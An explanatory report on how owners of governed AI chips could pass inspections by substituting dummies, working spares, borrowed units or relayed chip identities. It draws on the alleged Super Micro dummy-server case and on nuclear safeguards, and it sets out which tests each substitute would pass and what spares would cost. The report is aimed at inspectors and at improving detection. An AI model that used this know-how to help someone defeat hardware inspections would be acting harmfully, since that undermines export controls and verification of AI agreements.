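# Substituting decoy or spare chips to pass inspections of governed AI hardware

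## What an inspection has to establish, and how substitution defeats it

Some AI chips are subject to rules about where they may be, who may own them, how they must be configured or what they may run. If somebody is entitled to check that a chip follows such a rule, it is a *governed chip*. The check may involve sending an inspector to a data centre to look at the hardware. *Substitution* means showing the inspector one piece of hardware as if it were another.

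Suppose a site's owner has declared 1,000 chips and tampered with 50 of them, perhaps to remove a limit on what they can run. An inspector asks to see 20. If she picks the 20 at random from the site's list and the owner brings out those 20, she has about a 65% chance of getting at least one tampered chip. If the owner can bring out a good chip each time she picks a tampered one, her chance drops to zero. Better instruments for finding tampering will not help, because none of the chips she examines have been tampered with.

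### Why anyone would inspect AI chips

Today, the reason to inspect AI chips is export control. The United States restricts where its most advanced AI chips may go, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions. But once a chip has left the exporter, the buyer can resell it or ship it on. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre, read the serial numbers on a random sample and compare the results with what the company reported to BIS. They rate such visits as highly effective but costly and invasive. A visit works best when the inspector already knows which chips should be there. BIS's files are a poor guide to that because they add up shipments over time and do not show what a site holds now. This is why there is interest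 in a *registry*, a record of which chips exist, who holds them and where, kept by someone other than the owner.

The other reason is that states might one day agree to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to hold back unless it can trust that its rivals are holding back too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) works through a hypothetical treaty of this sort. Each state would tell an international body the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, keep its data-centre chips in declared facilities, and make sure that the chips retained any design features the treaty required. Inspectors would have to check all of this.

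It is hard to build a chip that nobody can tamper with, because the owner has the chip for years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports a general understanding among hardware security specialists that unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's defences. Those defences include *attestation*, in which a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of its identity and of the software it runs. Sealing the chip in a protective case is also difficult, because cooling and very fast data links both have to cross the wall of the case, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out, and there is little evidence so far that tamper-proofing works in practice.

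Ansari (2026) concludes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that protection against companies and smaller groups only has to make cheating cost more than complying. States can afford laboratories that edit the circuits of individual chips, so Ansari's realistic aim against them is for an attack to leave evidence that can be found later. Shavit is fairly optimistic about this evidence, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that an owner could hardly hide from a later examination. Tools for such an examination exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts US government security controls to AI, recommends X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing for critical hardware.

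All of this assumes that the chip with the damage is the chip in the X-ray machine.

### What carries a name, and how easily the name comes off

A governed chip is several objects, one inside another. The innermost is the die, the piece of silicon that computes. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies next to memory on a wiring layer (the interposer) to form a package. The package goes onto a module or board, boards go into a server, and servers go into a rack. An *identifier* is any mark or value that names one unit at one of these levels.

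| Layer | Typical identifier | What it takes to separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Secret key, fused in at manufacture | Extracting the key with laboratory methods |
| Package | Markings on the surface | Remarking the surface |
| Module or board | Serial number, printed and also stored electronically | Unsoldering the package and mounting it on another board |
| Server | Maker's label and serial-number sticker | Peeling off a sticker |
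| Rack | Chassis serial number, with slot and tray positions | Sliding out a server |

A board's identifier is easy to confuse with its chip's. Arch Linux's manual page for *nvidia-smi*, Nvidia's standard command-line tool, describes a serial number that matches the one printed on the board and a separate identifier for the GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) that appears on no physical label. An inspector can read the serial number off the board but has to log in to the machine to read the GPU's identifier. Several GPUs may also share one board serial number, so a list of those numbers may not identify every chip.

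In rack-sized systems, the software also reports the serial number of the chassis that holds each GPU, along with the GPU's slot, tray and position, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026). Nvidia's manual for its rack switches gives an example reading of tray 0, slot 5 and a chassis number. This information helps an inspector find the right location, but the software will report the same location for any GPU the owner puts there.

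People move dies from one board to another commercially. Late in 2023, pictures circulated of gaming cards in China, stripped in bulk so that their graphics chips and memory could go onto new boards for servers. heise online's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* suggests that the leftover boards and coolers may have gone into counterfeits with an older chip inside. There is also a repair trade for data-centre models. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports one Shenzhen firm's claim that it could handle up to 200 Nvidia AI chips a month. A board's serial number is therefore rather weak evidence about the silicon on it, though it is good evidence about the board itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts even the computing parts, memory and interposer within a package as separable components.

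The identifiers that are hardest to move are deepest in the hardware, where an inspector cannot see them. To read them, she needs the unit switched on and some way to query it. A *hardware fingerprint*, a set of measurements of a chip's small manufacturing differences, would also identify the silicon itself, but only if somebody recorded it while the chip was still in trusted hands (a step known as *enrolment*).

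### Four kinds of substitution

The crudest substitute is the *dummy*, a non-working replica of a chip, board or server. It passes if the inspector checks only its appearance and label, but not if she asks for it to be switched on and made to compute something. American prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China.

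A *spare* is a genuine, compliant unit that the owner holds back and shows in place of one that is missing or tampered with. It runs, and an X-ray shows nothing wrong. If the inspector has asked for a unit by serial number, the owner also has to put that number on the spare. Avellar and Grunewald describe this as serial-number swapping, which means taking the identifier off one chip and attaching it to another. The key inside the spare does not change, so an electronic check against a good registry would still show the wrong identity.

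A *borrowed unit* is also genuine, but it is brought in from another site for the inspection. The owner doesn't have to buy anything. However, the unit is already in somebody's records, and it is missing from its original site while it is on loan. Two inspectors working at both sites on the same day could catch this, but one inspector who visits the sites in turn might unknowingly count the same unit twice.

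The fourth kind, *relayed identity*, targets the electronic check. A genuine chip elsewhere answers on behalf of the unit being inspected, so the inspector receives a valid signature from the wrong chip. Copying the genuine chip's key has much the same effect, without needing that chip to reply each time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make other chips pass for it, and judges that existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states.

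An owner can combine these methods. A dummy that relays answers from the real chip passes both a label check and an identity check, though the dummy itself is still not a working chip.

### Identity, integrity and completeness

An inspector has to establish whether a chip is the one named in the records (identity), whether it is unaltered (integrity), and whether there are other chips she has not been shown (completeness). Proposals for chip inspections mostly treat these questions separately. Baker describes separate procedures for detecting missing declared chips, undeclared chips, and tampering. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector checks identity before integrity. She first matches the chip's serial number against the one she requested, which is also her evidence that the owner has not sold the chip, and then reads its logs and looks for signs of tampering.

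At the site with 1,000 declared chips, the inspector might X-ray 20 chips and find them all in perfect condition, but have no reliable way to tell which chips they are. She would learn only that the owner has 20 good chips, which was never in doubt. If she instead reads all 1,000 serial numbers and every one matches, the 50 tampered chips may well be among them, correctly labelled. If she only counts, she will reach 1,000 even if some of the boxes are dummies.

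An inspector who has verified the identity and condition of every declared chip still cannot rule out an undeclared one. According to Baker, it could be among the declared servers, in a room that supposedly holds no chips, or in a secret room, or staff could carry it out of each room before the inspector enters. *Reconciliation*, which means checking that the units present match those in the facility's records, deals with this inside one facility. For finding a second, hidden facility, Baker and colleagues list other methods, including intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

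Dummies, spares and relayed answers all target the identity check, and they make the integrity check useless because it is then applied to the wrong object. A borrowed unit can also pass the identity check if the records are unclear about which site should hold it. Inspectors can catch it by counting the units at both sites at the same moment and adding up the totals.

### Swapping, restoring, and what a swap costs

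Instead of swapping out a tampered chip, an owner can restore it before the inspection. Shavit describes a mild version in which the owner doesn't install the required firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, until shortly before the inspection. The suggested answer is to make the chip attest to its firmware at some earlier date. Restoring a chip needs no extra hardware, but it interrupts whatever the chip was doing and works badly when the tampering was physical. Repair shops in China charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg, but they make chips work again, which is a different task from making an opened package look unopened.

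An owner who swaps in another chip instead of restoring the tampered one needs extra hardware but has nothing to repair. The inspector never sees the tampered chip, which can keep running in another building during her visit. Short notice may therefore catch an owner who needs three days to restore 50 chips, but it does little to stop one who already has spares ready.

The price of the second piece of hardware depends on whether it has to work. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on Chinese black-market sites in mid-2025, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. At that price, one spare for each of the 50 tampered chips would cost $2.25 million to $2.65 million. If the inspector wants to see whole servers, the owner has to buy whole servers. One with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips cost more than 3 million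 yuan (roughly $420,000), according to PUKMEDIA's *China Sees Boom in Nvidia AI Chip Repair Business*. An owner who can buy lawfully probably pays less, though still a great deal.

Replicas are far cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a used, broken gaming card, bought for $222, whose die turned out to be plastic and marked with a production date of 2030. A convincing dummy server would presumably cost more, but a working H100 cost at least 200 times as much as the fake card, so a forger could spend many times $222 on a replica and still pay less than for a real chip.

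A careful owner would also need to spend less than $2.25 million on spares. The owner only needs spares for the tampered chips that the inspector asks to see, and a random sample of 20 chips from 1,000 will include, on average, one of the 50 that were tampered with. Three spares would be enough for about 98% of visits. They would cost $135,000 to $159,000 at the black-market price, and the owner could use them between visits or sell them afterwards. They wouldn't look suspicious, because a site this size has good reason to keep a few spares for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year, so a site with 1,000 would expect to replace four or five a year.

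That calculation holds only if the owner can pass off a spare as the requested chip by relabeling it. If the inspector checks a key inside the die, buying more spares doesn't help, because the response has to come from the real chip or from a copy of its key.

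## The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors in New York allege that people working with Super Micro diverted restricted servers to China and put thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, in warehouses in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors say the dummies stood in for the real servers when Super Micro's own compliance team did an audit in August 2025 and when the Commerce Department visited that December.

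A Manhattan court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It charges three men with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company confirmed its connection the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and said that it is not a defendant.

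Sun has since pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two, and nearly everything known about how the scheme worked still comes from prosecutors' allegations.

### How the servers allegedly reached China

The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. In this account, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China. The indictment covers servers with Nvidia's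 H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Exporting any of these to China required a licence, which nobody involved had.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors' specific figure for diversion is at least $510 million, about a fifth of that total, and covers only the few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports tend to give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted.

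The number of servers is less clear. An FBI official mentions hundreds of diverted servers in the Justice Department's release, but only "significant quantities" in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. $510 million would buy about 1,200 servers at $420,000 each, roughly the Chinese price of a server with eight B200s. Company-1 probably paid less per server and so got more.

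Reports also differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) puts the start around 2024. A later version of the same Reuters story, published by AsiaOne (2026) under the same title, gives October 2023. Both could be right if the planning began in 2023 and the purchases in 2024.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to Nonproarchive. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that the defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

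Asking about space was sensible, since anyone who buys $2.5 billion worth of servers needs somewhere to run them. But the people vouching for the customer allegedly forged the lease. The team would have learned more by calling the landlord, or by visiting the building to check whether it had enough power and cooling for thousands of servers.

### August 2025: the manufacturer's audit

Super Micro, the seller, sent the first inspectors. In August 2025, its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the team saw replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The U.S. Department of Justice published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. If the audit covered the servers that left in the spring, those had been gone for about three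 months.

The public accounts describe a count but mention no tests. A non-working replica does not start, so if the 2,107 included replicas, the auditors either switched on none of the replicas or disregarded the result. They probably did read serial numbers, because a count of boxes means little unless the numbers match the seller's records. Reading them would not have exposed replicas that carried the right stickers.

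Super Micro was better placed than most inspectors to check the servers, because it had built them. It presumably knew which boards it had put in each one and what a healthy server reports at startup, and its engineers could have checked a sample in an afternoon.

The people involved may have mattered more than the method. Nonproarchive summarises an allegation that Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to Digitimes, the aim was to avoid scrutiny of the data centres where the servers were supposed to be. EconoTimes adds that one auditor, who may or may not be the same person, was away and lodging with a buyer in Southeast Asia. No technical test is much use if the inspector would rather not find anything, because the inspector can choose which servers to open and accept an excuse for any that won't start.

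The audit also depended on people inside a company that stood to lose a very large customer. Liaw sat on the board and presumably outranked everyone on the compliance team. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the defendants deceived the company too, and the prosecutors' account supports this for the compliance team. The company's independent directors, helped by a law firm and a consultancy, have opened an investigation that also covers its trade compliance programme. In August 2026 the company maintained that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

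### December 2025: the Commerce Department's check

The second inspection was a post-shipment verification, in which the Commerce Department checks after an export that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. An officer came to see servers that Company-1 supposedly had in storage. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker used some of the same replicas that the auditors had seen in August to prepare for the visit.

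A surveillance camera recorded the preparations on 18 December, the day before the inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two men unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to take off and put on labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. They relabelled the replicas as well as the boxes, which suggests they expected the officer to open some of the boxes.

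The release does not explain why replicas that had already been through one audit needed new labels. Perhaps the Commerce Department was asking about different purchases, so the replicas had to match a different list. In that case, the same replica had one serial number in August and another in December. If the August auditor had put a numbered seal on each server or photographed its scratches, and had shared those records with the Commerce Department, the department could have noticed the change.

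During the visit, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer. AsiaOne reports that he is accused of making false statements to the Commerce officer about servers that were already in China. An inspector who cannot tell what is in a warehouse by looking has to rely on what people there say, and a law firm's assistant sounds more independent than a broker with a stake in the sale. The officer could have checked Sun's story by calling the firm.

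Prosecutors did not say in their announcements whether the officer opened a box or switched on a server, or what the result of the visit was. In both announcements, they describe the staging as "an attempt to pass" the inspection. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, writes that the defendants used the replicas "to fool" the Commerce Department, which suggests that the attempt worked. But her article relies on the Justice Department's release, where prosecutors do not claim this. The charges do not establish whether it worked either, because people can be guilty of conspiring to deceive an inspector even if the deception fails.

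The August audit, which produced a recorded count of 2,107, is therefore better evidence that dummies can work. The December visit shows only that somebody thought dummies might get past a government officer and put some effort into it.

### What exposed the scheme

The official announcements credit the FBI, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and the Justice Department's National Security Division with the investigation, but don't explain what started it. As evidence of the concealment, they describe the camera footage and messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team and the authorities. Neither announcement mentions an inspector finding a server that did not work.

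Investigators may have been investigating Company-1 before December, in which case the Commerce visit could have been part of that work, or the visit may have prompted the investigation. Prosecutors filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, 89 days after the hair-dryer footage. That is quick for a case with billions of dollars of transactions in several countries, so it seems somewhat more likely that the investigation began before December, but this is a guess.

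Whatever its result, the December visit led to some of the most striking evidence in the case, because the coming inspection forced the brokers to go to the warehouse and handle the replicas. Preparing many dummies takes people, space and time, and leaves more traces than forging an invoice. An inspection can therefore help expose a fraud even if the inspector sees nothing wrong. This is hard to rely on, since it requires a camera in the right place and an investigator who later obtains the recording.

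### The pleas and the trial date

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to the three conspiracy counts in the March indictment and a fourth count of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Freifeld reported the date, citing the court docket. The plea became public the next day through newly unsealed documents, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*.

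EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement dated 12 November. Sun almost certainly reached a deal earlier, because Constantin reported in October that the plea was part of one. The November date may be when the written agreement was filed or released. In October the terms were still secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. EconoTimes has since reported that Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, so he could become a witness against Liaw. Sun is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

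Sun admitted in his guilty plea that he joined the conspiracies, which makes the general story of diversion and concealment hard to doubt. He did not necessarily admit every detail. The October news reports attribute the dummy servers, the hair dryer and the false statements to the indictment and do not quote Sun describing them in court. The claims about what Liaw and Chang did remain allegations.

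Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). In July, Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave his trial date as 2 November 2026. In a late October blog post, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Patel (2026) reported that the trial was moving to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to the defence. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027 but did not say whether this was for the trial. The May date may reflect a second postponement.

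Chang is still at large. Prosecutors believe that he lives in Taiwan.

### Which tests the replicas would have failed

The simplest test is to switch servers on. If most of the 2,107 were replicas, the auditors would have needed to try only two or three. However, a server with eight data-centre GPUs needs several kilowatts under load, some models need liquid cooling, and a warehouse may have neither the power nor the cooling. The inspector might have to take a few servers to a data centre and test them there, which is a small inconvenience compared with $510 million of missing hardware.

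The inspector could also ask why the servers were in boxes. AI servers are expensive and lose value as newer ones appear, so a buyer normally wants them running. Some storage is normal while a data centre is being built, but if servers are still in storage months after delivery, the inspector should return once the owner has installed them and ask to see them compute.

Opening a server's case is easier than switching the server on, because it needs no special power supply, and it would show whether the server is an empty shell. The prosecutors' announcements do not describe what was inside the replicas, and a careful forger could fill one with old or broken boards that only a specialist would recognize as wrong. An inspector who opens a server should therefore bring photographs of the inside of a real one, or somebody who has built one.

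Inspectors can also examine the labels for signs that they were moved. Even if a hair dryer gets a sticker off in one piece, it may leave stretched edges or traces of older glue underneath. Manufacturers can also use labels that tear or show a pattern when lifted. Examining the labels would have been a good test in December, when the brokers were moving stickers on the eve of the visit. But a label may have been moved for an innocent reason, such as a repair, and the check would not detect new labels that a forger had printed to look genuine.

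Prosecutors in Houston allege that Nvidia's markings were stripped off real goods at a US warehouse and replaced with the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN, EconoTimes reports. Unlike in the Super Micro case, the labels allegedly hid real hardware. In both cases, officials relied on labels that the smugglers could change in minutes.

These tests are much less effective against an owner who has working spares. Company-1, for example, could have kept a few real servers and moved the labels of missing ones onto them.

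| Test | Non-working replica | Working spare with a missing server's label |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Passes | Passes |
| Read the serial number on the label | Passes | Passes |
| Check whether somebody has moved the label | May fail | May fail |
| Open the case | Fails, unless the contents are convincing | Passes |
| Switch it on and run a computation | Fails | Passes |
| Compare the serial numbers stored inside with the label and the maker's records | Fails | Fails, unless the owner has also changed the stored numbers |

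As with single chips, the owner needs only as many spare servers as the inspector tests. Five servers at $420,000 each would cost $2.1 million, about 0.4% of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

Five spares are enough only if the owner controls which servers the inspector tests, or has time to move the labels after she chooses. Suppose that 100 of the 2,107 servers were real and the rest were replicas. If the inspector picked five at random and tested them without letting them out of her sight, the chance that all five were real would be less than one in four million. But if she read out five serial numbers and waited in the office while the staff fetched the servers, as an auditor whom the owner had befriended might agree to do, the staff could move those labels onto real servers, and 100 would be more than enough.

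Neither inspection seems to have used the last test in the table, though Super Micro could presumably have run it from its assembly records. A relabelled spare would have failed because its stored board numbers would not have matched those records. An owner can respond by changing the stored numbers or moving the original boards into the spare. Both take more skill than relabelling a server with a hair dryer, and Company-1 could not have moved the original boards if they were in China.

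## Dummies and borrowed items in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors were planning for dummy items long before anyone smuggled AI servers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using uranium or plutonium from their civilian nuclear industry to build them. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. The agency calls this work safeguards, and its inspectors began field visits in 1962.

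In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) lists ways a country might conceal a diversion, meaning the removal of material for a forbidden purpose. The country might falsify records, tamper with the agency's cameras or obstruct its inspectors. It might also replace the missing items with less valuable ones, such as dummy fuel assemblies, or borrow material from another facility for the inspection. Both of these last two methods have direct counterparts in AI hardware. The less valuable substitute could be an empty shell or a server with old chips in a new model's case.

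### What a count can miss

Fuel for a power reactor comes in assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods filled with uranium pellets. The IAEA defined *item counting* in the 2001 edition of its glossary as counting items to check the number in the operator's records. *Item identification* means matching each assembly to its own entry in those records, using data unique to it. The agency tracks fuel assemblies by serial number, according to Baker.

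An inspector who counts 120 assemblies and reads 120 correct serial numbers still has to measure them to know whether any contain uranium. If her measurement differs from the declaration by more than chance explains, the IAEA calls the difference a defect, and it grades defects by how much is missing. The table combines the glossary's three grades with the methods and accuracies in the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

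| Grade | What is missing | Example with fuel assemblies | How inspectors look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross defect | All or most of an item's material | A dummy assembly without uranium | Counting, and quick measurements with a yes-or-no result |
| Partial defect | Some fraction of it | An assembly with some of its fuel rods replaced by steel ones | Weighing, and radiation measurements accurate to a few per cent |
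| Bias defect | A small fraction | Many assemblies, each with slightly less uranium than declared | Laboratory analysis of samples, typically accurate to better than 1% |

The agency needs all three because a country can steal the same amount in different ways. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a country could get that by emptying a few containers or by taking a little from each of many. Baker explains that inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. Bias defects in finished fuel are hard to check for because inspectors cannot sample a sealed rod without cutting it open. One solution in the IAEA's 2001 glossary is to take sample pellets at the fuel factory's rod-loading stations.

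Switching on a server to see whether it works will expose a gross defect, such as an empty case. But a server with only six of its eight GPUs, a partial defect, may well still start up and compute. To catch this, the inspector has to count the GPUs inside or time a task that needs all eight. Bias defects are much less of a worry with chips, because nobody can remove 1% of each GPU and combine the pieces into a new one.

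### Measuring something a dummy lacks

Fuel that has been in a reactor is intensely radioactive, and operators store it in deep pools of water. Fast electrons from the fuel make the water glow blue, an effect known as Cerenkov radiation. A steel dummy does not produce this glow, so an inspector at the edge of the pool or on a bridge over it can tell irradiated fuel from other objects by aiming a viewing device straight down at the top of each assembly. The device works with the lights on, and nobody has to lift an assembly out of the water.

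To detect whether someone has removed a few rods from a fuel assembly, the IAEA has a more elaborate instrument, the Passive Gamma Emission Tomographic System. This watertight ring of detectors measures the radiation coming from the assembly and can reveal a single missing rod.

Fresh uranium fuel emits far less radiation than spent fuel, so inspectors can test it by placing a neutron source beside it. Neutrons from the source split some of the uranium atoms, and a detector counts the new neutrons released. A rod filled with lead might weigh about as much as a real one, but it would not produce those new neutrons.

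Asking a server to run a computation is somewhat similar, because the inspector supplies the stimulus and checks the response. In light of the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that equipment works. They also want the company to submit its representatives' names and credentials before the visit, so that inspectors can check who is showing them around.

### Seals and cameras between visits

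A measurement shows only what was there when it was taken. To avoid remeasuring everything on each visit, the IAEA seals material it has already checked, or points a camera at it. If the seal is intact or the recording shows no movement, the old measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

The IAEA uses two types of seal. A passive seal has no electronics and can be used only once. It carries a number, and its body has unique markings that help inspectors recognise a counterfeit. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and logs every opening, with cryptography to protect the log. With either type, inspectors must also examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could cut through the back of the container without disturbing a seal on the front.

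The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that in 2009 it made 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities, had 1,133 video cameras in place and checked about 28,000 seals. That is around 14 seals per inspection. A broken seal or a gap in a recording does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors measure again to find out.

Inspectors also use seals during an inspection to avoid measuring the same item twice and to "freeze" material until they can get to it. In the Super Micro warehouse, an inspector could have sealed a few randomly chosen boxes and opened them later in a data centre, without watching them on the way.

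Servers in a data centre are harder to seal for months at a time than spent fuel, because technicians need to open them. At a site with 1,000 GPUs, replacing failed ones would break only a handful of seals a year, but replacing fans, drives and cables would break others. That seems manageable if an inspector can reseal the servers from time to time. However, a seal wouldn't show what the owner did to a server over the network, a problem that doesn't arise with spent fuel.

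### Borrowing, and visiting several sites at once

Borrowed fuel passes any measurement, just as a borrowed chip would. Suppose reactor A is missing ten fuel assemblies and borrows ten of the same type from reactor B. The inspectors visit A and find everything in order. A lorry then takes the assemblies back to B before the inspectors arrive there, and B passes too.

The IAEA counters borrowing with simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. That period has to be shorter than the time it takes to drive borrowed items from one facility to another. The facilities may be of the same type, such as two reactors, or they may handle the same material in turn, such as a fuel factory and the reactor it supplies.

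Simultaneous visits take many inspectors, but at fuel factories the IAEA can replace them with short-notice inspections on random dates. The operator sends operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors compare the data with what they find at the factory. Baker adds that operators have to declare certain deliveries and then hold the material for a set time, so that inspectors have a chance to see it. An operator who wants to borrow material has to decide what to report to the mailbox before knowing whether inspectors will come.

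Ordinary inspections give more warning. Under the standard agreement, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week at others, though it may make some visits unannounced. The same notice would leave time to substitute chips. In the Super Micro case, two men allegedly relabelled replicas the day before an inspection, and a week is long enough to fly in GPUs from another continent.

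### Serial numbers on missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had a related problem with missiles. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, each side declared where its nuclear missiles and bombers were and inspected the other's declared sites. A few of their treaties used serial numbers to help detect missiles that were not where they should have been. Baker classes these numbers as unique identifiers, which are known features that are hard to counterfeit quickly and so make a convincing substitute harder to produce.

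Besides the numbers, verification relied on satellites and on treaty limits on where certain equipment could be. In some START I inspections, inspectors could patrol the edge of the site, stand at the exits and search departing vehicles, which made it harder to smuggle out a banned item during the inspection. The two sides also kept a permanent watch on what left three missile assembly plants, with 30 monitors living near each plant. New START dropped this permanent watch, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

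Watching the doors for a day is much cheaper and would work at a data centre. An inspector should watch the entrances as well as the exits, since the owner may be bringing spares in.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Baker recounts that Iraq accepted inspections of its declared nuclear facilities, yet by the early 1990s had nearly made nuclear weapons with the help of secret ones. The safeguards of the time had a gap, because even a perfect count at every declared site would not have revealed the secret facilities.

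The IAEA had concentrated on whether countries' declarations were correct. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether they were also complete, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for supplementary agreements with individual countries. A country that adopts one has to report on more of its nuclear activities and, with some exceptions, let inspectors visit other places on its territory. The inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory check the cloth for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. But they still need to know where to go, and Baker finds that most leads on secret sites come from national intelligence agencies and that the IAEA has no good replacement for them.

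Not every country has adopted an Additional Protocol, so the old limit still applies in some countries. For 2024, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 31 countries without a protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material.

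The same limit applies to chips. An owner needs a dummy only if the inspector expects to find a chip. Company-1 allegedly needed thousands of replicas because Super Micro had records of what it had sold. If a chip was never recorded, its owner can keep it in an undeclared building without needing a dummy. Better tests for dummies might push a determined state to hide unrecorded chips instead, which is a good reason to start recording chips at the factory. Finding an undeclared building may be harder in one way than finding a nuclear site, because chips leave no particles behind for inspectors to swab. But a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat.

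### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Radiation is convenient to test for because nuclear material emits it on its own, and an inspector can often detect it without the operator's help. A forger would need other radioactive material of the right kind to fake it. To check that an AI chip works, the inspector has to see it compute, which requires power, cooling and software. Unlike radiation, the result of a computation can be sent over a network, so a chip in another building could have produced it. An inspector testing a server should therefore disconnect it from everything except her own equipment.

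Nuclear safeguards also depend on the inspectors' own instruments. The IAEA protects these against tampering, and inspectors can test them on reference materials with known properties. An inspector who reads a GPU's serial number from the owner's screen is instead trusting the owner's computer, which could display any number.

Radiation measurements show what a material is and how much of it is there, but not which particular kilogram it is. For uranium this is usually enough. The IAEA even uses the term "substitution" for a legal arrangement, found in some agreements, that lets a country release material from safeguards. The country must have the agency's consent and submit other material that meets set criteria for quantity and quality. An inspector looking for tampering cannot treat chips this way, because one untampered H100 does not make up for another that the owner has altered. The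 nuclear methods are therefore a good guide to dummies and borrowed units but offer much less help with spares, since a spare would pass the chip equivalent of every radiation test.

AI chips also make cheating easier because they are numerous and easy to move. Super Micro's audit of a single customer recorded 2,107 servers, which would hold nearly 17,000 GPUs if each had eight. Moving spent fuel takes a crane and a heavily shielded container, whereas a person could carry a GPU out in a rucksack.

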